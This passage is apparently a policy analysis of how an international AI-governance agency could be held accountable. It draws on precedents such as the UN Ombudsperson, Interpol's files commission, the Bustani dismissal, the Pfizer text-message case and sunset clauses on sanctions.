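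Members also need a way to overrule a court when it errs. The WTO had a formal procedure for this, but members had no realistic prospect of using it, so a dissatisfied member had to either obey the court or sabotage it. An AI agency could let two thirds of its members replace a court's interpretation of the treaty for future cases, while leaving the judgment in force for the parties.

### Judging secret evidence about AI

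Suppose inspectors accuse a company of hiding a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. The company says its chips were simulating the weather. The agency's evidence consists of computer logs, an intercepted message and tests of a model that the company denies training.

The logs are the easiest to handle. The company already knows their contents and only wants to keep them from its rivals, so the judges can close the courtroom. The intercept is harder because the company itself must not see it. The tests may show how to make a model do something dangerous, and if so, the judges will need to be careful about what they disclose even in their written reasons.

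In Kadi's second case, the Court of Justice said that an institution may sometimes have to withhold evidence from the applicant, but can never withhold it from the judges. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified, whether a summary would do, and how much weight to give evidence that the applicant could not answer. The General Court adopted a procedure for such material in 2015, though the institutions seem to have made little use of it. Britain goes further by appointing a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, to argue for the excluded person. The advocate usually can't discuss the secret material with the client. This would be a severe handicap in an AI case, because the company's own engineers are the people best able to explain an odd pattern in the logs. The advocate would need independent engineers with the same clearance.

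Judges can also get technical help. Europe's Unified Patent Court puts technically qualified judges on many of its panels. The International Court of Justice used outside experts in its first case, which concerned British warships that struck mines off Albania in 1946. It sent naval experts to the coast to work out whether lookouts would have seen somebody laying the mines. An AI court could have its own experts repeat the agency's tests. Judges can answer many other useful questions without much technical expertise, such as whether the inspectors left out evidence in the company's favour, or used a method on this company that they had not used on its competitors.

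Security clearance is a harder problem, because only governments grant it. The United States will not show intercepted communications to a Chinese judge, and may not trust a Dutch judge with them either. The treaty could bar the agency from acting against anyone on evidence its judges cannot see. Some guilty developers would escape under that rule, and a government with good intelligence might decide to act alone. Without the rule, the agency could find itself defending a sanction based on a summary written by someone else, as the Commission did in Kadi.

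## Complaints where no court has jurisdiction

Negotiators may refuse to put an AI agency under any court, and its immunity would then probably block lawsuits against it in national courts. Immunity is useful because, without it, a judge in Texas or Shenzhen could order inspectors to hand over their files or fine the agency for an unwelcome finding. But it also protects an agency that has done serious harm.

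### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010 UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where cholera was spreading. Their camp was beside a tributary of the Artibonite, a river that supplied tens of thousands of Haitians with water. Sewage from the camp reached the river and started an epidemic. *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, a brief from one of the lawsuits that followed, puts the toll at about 10,000 dead and close to a million sick.

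Section 2 of the treaty on the UN's immunities makes the UN immune "from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity. Section 29 obliges it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private claims. Victims in Haiti asked the UN for compensation in 2011, and in 2013 it refused to consider their claims because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. The UN's agreement with Haiti had also promised a claims commission, but nobody set one up.

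The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep the protection while ignoring the duty. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). It reasoned that the treaty allows only one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and doesn't link the two sections with words such as "if" or "provided that". The victims also argued that the UN had lost its immunity by breaking the treaty, but the court held that private people can't raise such a breach unless a government objects to it. No government had objected, and the United States had asked the court to uphold immunity. A second group of victims argued that the UN had waived immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for harm done by peacekeepers. The same court rejected that argument in *LaVenture v. United Nations* (2018).

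Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, said that "legally indefensible" was plainly wrong after the judgment, but that the UN, having kept its immunity, ought to offer the victims some remedy. That December the UN apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. Governments contributed only a small part of the money.

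Some international organizations have narrower immunity than the UN. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, has only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover all commercial activity. Indian villagers won that ruling in a suit over a coal plant, but they still lost the case because most of the conduct they complained about took place outside the United States. An AI agency's immunity would probably come from its own treaty and be closer to the UN's.

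The drafters of that treaty could avoid the wording that defeated the Haitians' claim by granting immunity "provided that" an independent body is available to hear the claim. They could also let the injured person rely on this condition without a government's help. A hostile national court might declare the body inadequate and take the case itself, so the treaty should also specify who decides whether the condition is met.

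### Five substitutes for a court

Several organisations have complaint bodies that could serve as models. They differ most in what happens after someone wins.

| Body | Who may complain | Who decides | Effect of a successful complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | People and groups on the Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions list | The Ombudsperson recommends; a committee of fifteen governments can object | The name comes off the list unless all fifteen object or one refers the case upwards |
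| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project may harm | Three panel members establish the facts; the Bank's board decides what to do | Usually a plan to correct the project |
| Interpol's files commission | Anyone who thinks Interpol holds data on them | Independent commission members | Interpol must correct or delete the data |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens, residents and companies | The Ombudsman | A recommendation the institution may reject |
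| Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) | Staff of the ILO and dozens of other organisations | Judges | Annulment of the decision, money or both |

### The UN Ombudsperson

From 2002, people on the UN's terrorism lists could ask their own government to take up their case with the government that had listed them. This did not help people whose own government disliked them. In 2006 the UN opened an office called the Focal Point, which forwarded requests to the sanctions committee. European courts found this inadequate, in Kadi's case and others. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) describes growing concern that European states might stop enforcing UN sanctions if their highest court ordered it. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson in 2009. The office is a substitute for a court, but it would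 probably not exist if real courts had not threatened the sanctions.

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to reject it. The WTO uses the same reverse consensus rule for its rulings, but here any member may also refer the case to the Security Council within the sixty days. The sanctions then continue until the Council decides, and a permanent member could probably veto the removal.

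Biersteker and van den Herik report that the committee has never rejected a recommendation, and no member is known to have referred one to the Council. By 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions, according to the Ombudsperson's own report (Malanjum 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*). The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure and granted 72, removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

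A success rate of more than two thirds is remarkable for people whom governments have labelled terrorists, but some of those who succeeded may have been listed correctly. The Ombudsperson asks whether there are sufficient grounds to keep the person on the list today, so somebody who belonged to al-Qaida and has since left may succeed. Malanjum (2024) states in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the review does not judge the original decision. The committee has accepted every recommendation, perhaps because its members find the reports convincing, or perhaps because an Ombudsperson avoids recommendations that would provoke a powerful member.

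The procedure is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee in June 2023. Gathering information took six months, discussions and the report took four, and the committee heard the report two months later. It removed his name in August 2024, fourteen months after receiving the petition. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven states did not answer the Ombudsperson's questions. Since June 2024, petitioners have received the full report with sensitive passages removed, instead of only a summary.

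The office is less independent than its voting rule suggests. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, and by March 2025 its renewal depended on budget approval, with no longer-term funding guaranteed. The UN Secretariat controls the travel money. During the UN's cash shortage, Ombudsperson Malanjum had to cancel an interview with a petitioner and could hold it only after the committee extended the deadline by two months. There is no deputy to protect the staff's independence when the post is empty, as it was for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. When Malanjum resigned in March 2025, with effect from October, the committee had no new chair. In August 2026 the Security Council's members still had not agreed on that year's committee chairs, according to Security Council Report (2026).

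The cash shortage affected the whole UN, and nobody has shown that a government deliberately deprived the office of money. But a government that disliked the Ombudsperson would find it much easier to delay a contract than to persuade fourteen other governments to reject a recommendation. An AI agency that copied the voting rule should also give its reviewer a fixed term, a deputy and a budget that the secretariat cannot cut.

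Most people under UN sanctions can't use the Ombudsperson because they are on lists other than the al-Qaida list, mostly connected with armed conflicts or weapons programmes. They still depend on the Focal Point, which the Security Council strengthened in July 2024. Removal from those lists normally needs consensus, so one government can block it. Evidence that would get someone off the al-Qaida list might therefore not get a person off another list, and that person's assets would stay frozen.

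### Fact-finding at the World Bank

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam it had financed on India's Narmada river. The panel's three members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank again, so they have less reason to please its managers. They examine whether the Bank followed its own policies, such as those on resettlement or environmental studies, but they cannot stop a project or award damages.

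In 1999 the World Bank planned to help China move about 58,000 poor farmers to land in Qinghai province that Tibetans and Mongols also used. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, complained on behalf of local people. The Bank's board approved the wider programme but held back the money for Qinghai until the Bank's Inspection Panel had investigated. In 2000 the panel reported that the Bank had broken several of its policies, including those on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples, and that some local people were afraid to speak freely. The Bank's managers proposed further studies, but important shareholders wanted the project to need the board's approval again after those studies. China rejected that condition, withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.

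The complaint therefore kept the Bank out of a bad project without necessarily protecting the people who lived there. It achieved that much because the board had withheld the money before the investigation started. A panel that reports after a dam's reservoir has filled, or after an AI agency has copied a company's model weights, can do much less. The case also shows that a panel's findings can have a large effect even if it has no power to punish, provided that the board receiving them is divided and the report is public.

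### Political notices at Interpol

Interpol passes information between national police forces. Its best-known tool is the red notice, a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone whom a member country wants to extradite. Some governments have used red notices to pursue dissidents and business rivals, although Interpol's constitution forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character.

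Anyone can ask the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files whether Interpol holds data on them, and can request its deletion, free of charge. The commission asks the country that supplied the data to justify it, then checks whether the case is mainly political or breaks Interpol's other rules. Its decisions have bound Interpol since 2017. The commission is supposed to answer a request for access within four months and a request for deletion within nine. The country can ask the commission to withhold information from the applicant, who may then have to argue against a case without seeing all of it.

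In 2013 the commission found that Russia's pursuit of Bill Browder, an investor who had campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials, was predominantly political, and Interpol deleted the data. But deletion can come too late. In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer arriving from Turkey, on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks after reviewing new information. A Moroccan court still approved his extradition that December, and he spent more than three years in detention before Morocco released him.

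Interpol could correct its own file but could not make Morocco act on the correction. Interpol now also checks red notices before it publishes them. This probably protects more people than later complaints can, because most targets learn of a notice only when they are arrested.

### What non-binding findings achieve

The European Parliament elects the European Ombudsman, who can inspect EU institutions' files and publish findings of maladministration but can't enforce them. By the Ombudsman's own count, institutions usually accept around four fifths of its proposals. Many of these concern late replies or access to documents, where institutions lose little by complying, so the figure is a weaker guide to how they respond in serious disputes.

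A case about the European Banking Authority, which helps supervise Europe's banks, shows what the Ombudsman's office can do at its best. In 2019 the authority allowed its executive director to leave to run a financial industry lobby group. The Ombudsman concluded in 2020 that the authority should have forbidden the move and should have cut off his access to confidential information as soon as it learned of his plans. The authority accepted her recommendations for future cases, but by then he had started his new job, and she could not reverse that. An AI agency would face the same problem whenever a senior inspector left for an AI developer.

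The office has less influence when the institution's leader has something to lose. In 2022 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the European Commission had handled a journalist's request for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had not properly looked for the messages. The finding embarrassed the Commission, but it did not change its position. The New York Times, which had made a similar request, went to court, and in May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal, which the Ombudsman had no power to do.

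### The dismissal of José Bustani

Because immunity also stops staff from suing their employer, most international organisations accept a special tribunal for employment disputes. Its judgments are binding, so in many organisations it is the closest thing to a court. In 2003 the ILO's tribunal ruled on the dismissal of an agency's head.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. Its members reappointed him in 2000, a year early and without opposition, for a term ending in May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him to leave. American officials accused him of financial mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, since OPCW inspectors in Iraq would have weakened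 the American case for war.

He refused to resign, and in March an American motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's council. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, then called a special meeting of the full membership. On 22 April the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed easily, although the 48 were only about a third of the membership. If abstentions had counted, dismissing him would have required 66 votes.

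In July 2003 the ILO's tribunal found Bustani's dismissal as head of the OPCW unlawful. The OPCW had argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by the members. The judges answered that the independence of international officials would mean little if members could end a fixed term whenever they lost confidence in an official. They ruled that members could remove a head only in exceptional cases such as grave misconduct, and only after a fair procedure. Bustani had received neither specific charges nor a proper chance to answer them. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 for moral injury, but did not return him to office, which his successor had already held for almost a year.

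The judgment makes it expensive to dismiss a head unlawfully, but the government behind the dismissal pays only a share of the damages, because they come from a budget to which all members contribute, including those who voted against it. A share of three years' salary is unlikely to deter a state that wants to change the course of an inspectorate before a war. Bustani's case is therefore strong evidence that compensation alone can't protect an agency's head from a determined member, even when the judges are independent and the ruling is clear.

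To protect the agency's head, a tribunal has to review a dismissal before it takes effect. An AI treaty could list the grounds for dismissal and require the tribunal to rule within, say, thirty days on whether the evidence meets them. Until then the members could suspend the head and let a deputy act, but could not appoint a successor. They need the power to suspend because the accusation might be true, and a head who was leaking model weights could do great harm in thirty days. The deputy would need some protection too, since a majority could otherwise suspend the head to get a more obedient replacement for a month.

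### Who would complain about an AI agency

Suppose an AI agency refuses a Korean company a licence for a training run that its rivals elsewhere have been allowed to do. The UN Ombudsperson's procedure fits this complaint fairly well, because a reviewer with access to the agency's files could compare the applications without showing the company its rivals' secrets. But fourteen months would be far too long. Much of the time in sanctions cases is spent getting information from governments. The AI agency would already hold most of the evidence, so a limit of thirty or sixty days might be realistic.

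The reverse consensus rule is riskier here than in sanctions cases. The UN can put someone back on its list if the Ombudsperson was wrong, but a dangerous model will still exist after the agency revokes the licence. A sensible compromise would let the reviewer's recommendation take effect by default for smaller training runs. For the largest ones, the reviewer could send the refusal back to officials who had not worked on it, and they would have to give new reasons.

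A researcher may not know that she is being monitored. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for tracking people with relevant skills, and an official could add somebody to a watch list because of her politics. The commission that oversees Interpol's files is the better model, since anyone can ask it to check the files and it can order a deletion. The AI agency should also record which governments received the researcher's data and tell each of them about any correction, or she might still lose a visa or a job because of a deleted entry. A body that only responds to complaints would miss most such cases, so it should also examine a random sample of files every year.

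Finally, an inspector might say that the agency dismissed him for refusing to soften a report on a powerful member. A staff tribunal could hear his case, but it might only award him money. The UN, for example, may pay compensation instead of reinstating an official it wrongly dismissed. The money would not correct the softened report. If the tribunal rules that the agency punished him for an honest finding, the treaty should therefore require a second team, from outside his old department, to inspect the site again and report directly to the governing board.

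## Transparency duties and the protection of secrets

A second inspection is useful only if somebody discovers that the first report was altered, and outsiders can't discover that if the agency publishes nothing. But governments and AI companies will not admit inspectors who leak. It is hard for the agency to disclose its own conduct while protecting other people's secrets because the two kinds of information often overlap. For example, the reasons for halting a training run may describe how the run worked.

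### Four duties

An agency can accept any of four duties of openness without accepting the others. They reveal different abuses and put different secrets at risk.

| Duty | Abuse it can reveal | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish decisions and reasons | A halt ordered on weak or shifting grounds | Training methods, or the intelligence behind a suspicion |
| Publish votes | A government shielding its own developer | Few secrets, but small states become easier to pressure |
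| Open the accounts to audit | Bribes, favoured suppliers, inspections that one member quietly pays for | The location of sensitive sites, through travel and equipment costs |
| Release documents on request | Private dealings between the head and a government or company | Potentially anything, so the duty needs exceptions |

Publishing votes lets a government that buys them check that it got what it paid for. A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy, but it also lets members escape blame. The IAEA elects its head by secret ballot, which seems right for an election. But governments that vote to find another state in violation should have to do so openly.

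### What the IAEA publishes, and what gets out

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose secrets they learn through their work. The agency's standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars it from sharing what it learns about a country with any other state or person, except for specific information that the board or the agency's own staff need. Each year the agency publishes a short statement of its conclusions but restricts access to the fuller report.

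Reports on disputed cases also start out restricted, but they rarely stay secret for long. The agency sent its members reports on Iran on 31 May 2025, and the Associated Press had seen a confidential one about Iran's uranium stockpile that same day, according to OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025). Such leaks inform the public, but the leaker chooses what to release and when. They are also weak evidence of how well the agency protects raw inspection data, because a report sent to so many governments was never likely to stay private.

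The IAEA's members appoint an outside auditor, normally the head of a national audit office. India's auditor general took over in 2022. The auditor's published reports cover the agency's finances and management, but not whether inspectors treated a country fairly. An internal oversight office can investigate staff, but it reports to the Director General and so is badly placed to investigate him.

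### Iran's claim that the agency leaked

In June 2025 Iranian media began publishing what they called secret Israeli documents. Sources told Fars, an Iranian news agency, that the documents showed "complete coordination" between the IAEA and Israel, and that confidential Iranian letters to the agency had reached Israel (Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). In July an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament said that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). This was the gravest charge, because Israel had killed several such scientists the month before.

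The published evidence is thin. It includes a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the agency apparently asked Grossi for a meeting, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and became head of the agency only in December 2019. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, described the documents as public records of Grossi's visits, messages arranging routine consultations, and some of the ambassador's personal emails.

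Iran may still have obtained real Israeli files. Grossi said that the information Iran claimed to have seized "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. But even an Iranian letter in an Israeli file wouldn't show how Israel got it. As an IAEA member, Israel lawfully receives the reports that go to all members, and in 2018 it revealed that its agents had stolen Iran's nuclear archive.

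The agency has made the opposite accusation. On 9 June 2025 Grossi said that Iran had secretly obtained and analysed confidential agency documents some years earlier. His report to members cited "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). In 2022 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Iranian officials used such documents about two decades ago to prepare misleading answers for inspectors, and some pages carried notes in Persian (Iran International). The evidence came from the archive that Israel stole, so Iran has a reason to dispute it. Even so, the public evidence that Iran obtained the agency's secrets is much stronger than the evidence that the agency gave Iran's secrets to Israel.

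A single official could still leak secrets. An outside investigator could check who had opened the relevant files, but the IAEA appears to have no independent body that could hear a complaint about a leak. The OPCW has a commission, appointed by its members, for disputes over breaches of confidentiality. An AI agency could set up a similar commission. It could also give each government a slightly different version of sensitive reports, so that investigators could trace a leaked page to the government that received it.

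The IAEA does at least publish accusations against its head. One of its circulars reproduces a letter in which Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, told Grossi that his delayed reaction to an Israeli attack could be considered "a kind of consent". Publishing such a letter is somewhat embarrassing for an agency but reveals no secrets.

### The Commission President's text messages

EU law lets any citizen or resident request documents from the EU's institutions. An institution may refuse a request to protect interests such as public security, international relations, commercial secrets or its own inspections. An applicant who is refused twice can complain to the Ombudsman or sue.

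The New York Times case over the Pfizer messages began in May 2022, when Matina Stevi, one of the newspaper's journalists, asked the Commission for all text messages between its president, von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, since the start of 2021. They had been in contact while the EU was buying Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. The central question was therefore what an applicant can do when an institution says it has nothing to release, which matters for any access law.

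Under the General Court's *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), judges presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it doesn't have a document. An applicant can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence, and the institution must then explain plausibly why it can't find the document. Stevi had a recorded interview in which Bourla said he and von der Leyen had exchanged texts. The Commission said it had searched thoroughly, but it could not tell the judges where its president's staff had looked, whether they had searched her phone, or whether anyone had deleted the messages. It could only assume that she had since changed phones.

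The Commission also argued that its staff would have registered the messages if they had contained anything important. The judges replied that an institution can't make the right of access meaningless by failing to register documents. As far as possible, it must keep records of its work in a predictable and non-arbitrary way. On 14 May 2025 they annulled the refusal because it breached the principle of good administration. They did not order the Commission to produce the messages and did not need to rule on the applicants' argument about what counts as a document.

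The Commission let the deadline for an appeal pass, according to The European Conservative's *Von der Leyen's 'Explanation' for Missing Pfizer Texts Fools No One*, and sent a new explanation on 28 July. Von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, had now checked her phone and found nothing (PBS). He read the messages in the summer of 2021, decided they only arranged phone calls, and did not keep them. By then another journalist had asked for them, according to heise online's *Pfizergate*. The European Ombudsman found it plausible that the texts no longer existed in 2025, but was concerned that the Commission might have failed to retain them. The affair also led to a censure motion in the European Parliament, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *This is not a text message* (2026), but von der Leyen survived it comfortably.

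Stevi won her case but received no messages, and nobody outside the Commission can now check whether they were as trivial as Seibert thought. The audit duty failed for a similar reason. The EU's auditors reported that they had received no information on the preliminary talks for the EU's largest vaccine contract. The same kind of dispute has already recurred, over a text message that a head of state sent von der Leyen during trade negotiations with Mercosur, the South American bloc. The European Ombudsman (2026) published the Commission's reply in that case in September 2026.

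A right to see an agency's documents is of little use unless the agency has a duty to keep them. If the head of an AI agency exchanges messages with a government about which laboratory to inspect, the agency's systems should archive them automatically. Somebody outside the head's office should decide which messages are too trivial to keep. Once someone requests documents, the agency should suspend any deletion.

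### Papers and hearings at the WTO

Most WTO documents are public as soon as members receive them. Under a 2002 decision, the minutes of meetings normally become public 45 days after circulation. The minutes matter because a body that works by consensus has few votes to publish. They record which government objected and why, so anyone can follow the American refusals to fill seats on the appeals court.

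The WTO's expert panels hear disputes in private by default, and each government's written arguments are confidential unless it publishes them. Another member can request a summary that it may release, but the government that wrote the arguments also writes the summary. Since 2005 some panels have opened hearings to the public when both sides agreed, usually closing them while confidential business information was discussed. The WTO publishes the final rulings in full except for such information, which makes up for much of the secrecy. An AI tribunal could adopt the same rules, although a government with an embarrassing case would rarely agree to an open hearing.

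### Who learns what under the MIRI draft

The commentary to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites the IAEA's confidentiality rule as a precedent. But that rule stops the agency from giving what it learns to individual governments, whereas the draft gives the United States and China everything the secretariat has. Two of the draft's own rules also conflict. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may tell the governing council only what is pertinent to the agreement, but the secretariat may not filter anything it sends to the council's two members. Both governments therefore get any detail an inspector gives the secretariat.

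Other countries are entitled to very little information. The secretariat may tell them which tests it runs on AI models and summarise the results, but it doesn't have to. They are sure to see almost no documents except proposed amendments, which the council must circulate with an explanation, and the public statement that follows an attack on a data centre. A government that suspected the agency of inspecting it more often than its neighbours would have no right to see the inspection figures.

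The agency's head may release detailed information to the parties or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". Because the treaty's purpose is to prevent extinction, the head could justify almost any disclosure about AI on that ground, including a company's secrets. Yet the clause doesn't help anyone find out whether the head favours one country, because the answer would seldom affect humanity's survival. Either council member can veto the secretariat's decisions, but a veto is useless once a document is online. The clause would be safer if it required a second official's consent and a warning to the owner of the information, except when a delay of hours would matter.

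### Reporting the agency itself

The draft's whistleblower article protects people who give credible information, in good faith, about violations of the agreement or "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". It covers employees, contractors and public officials, so an inspector could qualify, but whether it would protect him depends on what he reports.

If he reveals that the head has passed a Korean company's secrets to its rival, the article might apply, because the secretariat has a duty to protect commercial secrets and the head has arguably violated the agreement. If he reveals that the head sends inspectors to one country ten times as often as to another, the article probably wouldn't apply, because no article requires equal treatment. It almost certainly wouldn't apply to a report that the head had hired relatives.

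Even a protected inspector would have trouble using the article. It covers reports to the coalition or to a party, so he must go either to the organisation he is accusing or to a government, and not to a newspaper. The ban on retaliation applies to the parties, so although the secretariat has to protect his identity, the article doesn't forbid it to dismiss him. If a government punished him, the council would judge the case, and either the United States or China could block a finding.

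Existing organisations already face this danger. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official in Geneva, gave French authorities an internal report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The UN treated this as misconduct, suspended him the next year for passing on a confidential document, and cleared him only in January 2016. He had gone to the government best placed to investigate the crimes, which is the route the MIRI draft offers.

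A few more sentences in the article could close the gap. They could explicitly protect reports of misconduct by the agency's officials and council members, bind the agency as well as the parties, and let staff report to a reviewer whom the agency's head can't dismiss. They could also protect reports to the press if the reviewer hasn't acted within a set time, as long as those reports leave out model weights, training methods and similar material.

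### Between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise between transparency and secrecy is to delay publication. An agency that halted a training run could publish the order, the rule it relied on and the votes within a day, and the reasons after ninety days. Delay works for secrets that lose their value, such as the date of a surprise inspection, but not for a method of making training ten times as efficient, which may be just as dangerous a year later. Publication should be automatic unless somebody justifies a longer delay, because otherwise officials will keep finding reasons to postpone disclosures that embarrass them.

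For material that has to stay secret, the agency can admit reviewers with security clearance. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the intelligence services' use of surveillance, has access to their files, and reports every year. The prime minister publishes the report and may leave passages out. Such a reviewer can find abuses that no outsider would see, but the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment. In an AI agency, much of the sensitive material would come from national intelligence services, and Scher and colleagues note that these services' sharing arrangements may forbid disclosure even to oversight bodies. The treaty would have to count the reviewer as part of the agency under these arrangements, and some governments might then share less.

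An AI agency could tell the public more by publishing summaries that have been independently checked. The European Commission removes business secrets from the competition decisions it publishes, and a hearing officer can reject a company's claim that a passage is secret. An AI agency could publish a few pages on each compliance finding, and an outside auditor who had read the whole file could certify that nothing left out would change a reader's mind. Outsiders could spot what the IAEA's resolution on Iran omitted in June 2025 only because the board also published the inspectors' report. When a report must stay secret, the auditor has to compare it with the published summary on the public's behalf.

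The same auditor could certify a yearly table of how many chip clusters each country had declared and how often inspectors had visited. The table would make selective inspection obvious without revealing anything the inspectors had found.

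## Mandates that expire unless renewed

Members of an agency may learn from its published inspection figures that it is treating one country unfairly, but they still need enough votes to stop it. A sunset clause makes this easier by ending a power on a set date unless the members renew it. Supporters of the power then have to gather enough votes to keep it, and opponents only have to block the renewal.

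How much an expiring mandate helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose a board of fifteen has given its secretariat the power to pause training runs, and some members now regret it.

| Votes a decision needs | Members needed to repeal a permanent power | Members needed to stop a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 10 | 6 |
| Every member | 15 | 1 |

If decisions need only a majority and every member votes, an expiry clause changes nothing except that the board must hold a vote. Under a two-thirds rule, the clause makes the power much easier to end. Under unanimity, any one member can end an expiring power by voting against renewal, whereas ending a permanent power requires every member to agree.

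A scheduled review is a much weaker check than a mandate that expires, because the power continues if the members can't agree. Scher and colleagues propose a review of this kind, a conference held every three years. An interim agreement commits its members to negotiate permanent terms by a certain date, but it often stays in force while they argue.

### The reverse veto

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Ending sanctions also requires a resolution, so any one permanent member can keep open-ended sanctions in place. The legal scholar David Caron called this the reverse veto.

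*Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon 2014) traces governments' demand for sunset clauses to the UN sanctions on Iraq. The Security Council imposed those sanctions in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States refused for years to ease them despite the hardship they caused. Most of them ended only in 2003, after the American invasion. The United States and Britain objected to sunset clauses, arguing that a time limit would weaken their leverage because the target would expect to get away with doing less. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the sanctions, though any of the five permanent members could veto an extension.

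Twelve months became the most common time limit for UN Security Council sanctions in civil wars, while sanctions over terrorism and nuclear weapons mostly had no end date. The limit did not always keep sanctions short. The Council imposed sanctions on Liberia in 2003 to support a peace agreement, renewed them in December 2013 although most observers thought they had served their purpose, and ended them in 2016. An expiry date is useful against a power that somebody actively opposes, but members may renew a power that is merely no longer needed because that is easier than arguing about it.

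The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the experts who monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, which ended the monitoring but left the sanctions in force. Russia also called for a sunset clause on the sanctions themselves, according to CSIS's *Russia's Veto*. An AI treaty with a permanent ban and a yearly mandate for inspectors would have the same weakness, since a member could block the inspectors' renewal while claiming to support the ban.

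### What holdouts obtained in the EU

Until September 2026, the EU's sanctions on named Russians lapsed every six months unless all member governments renewed them. Hungary used this to bargain, agreeing to a renewal in March 2025 after the other governments dropped several names, including Russia's sports minister. By the autumn of 2026, Hungary's Viktor Orbán could no longer block sanctions, but two other governments did, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen nicht wie geplant* (2026).

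Early that September, Slovakia blocked a twelve-month renewal, according to *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (Machová, 2026). On 14 September the governments failed to agree even on six months and gave themselves another week. *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (Euronews, 2026) attributed the deadlock to France and Slovakia, which wanted Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek billionaire, removed from the list. Latvia strongly opposed this.

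On 22 September the ambassadors agreed to remove Usmanov and another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, from the sanctions list at the request of France and Luxembourg. In return, they extended the remaining sanctions for 36 months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Fridman's removal had some legal support, because the EU's General Court had annulled his original listing in 2024. Usmanov had lost his case that year, so his removal probably had more to do with the deadline than with the law.

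The longer term removes five chances for a veto before September 2029. It also makes it easier for governments to leave a doubtful name on the list, although the person can still sue. The EU had already used Article 122 to take the Russian central bank's assets out of the six-month cycle.

If an AI agency's power to inspect needed unanimous renewal every six months, a government could threaten to block renewal unless inspectors dropped a case against its own developer. The sunset clause would then cause selective enforcement, one of the abuses it was meant to prevent. A two-thirds rule would make this harder, because the government would need allies to block renewal.

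### How UN sanctions on Iran returned

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Its negotiators knew that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231 therefore let any state in the deal trigger what became known as the snapback by notifying the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

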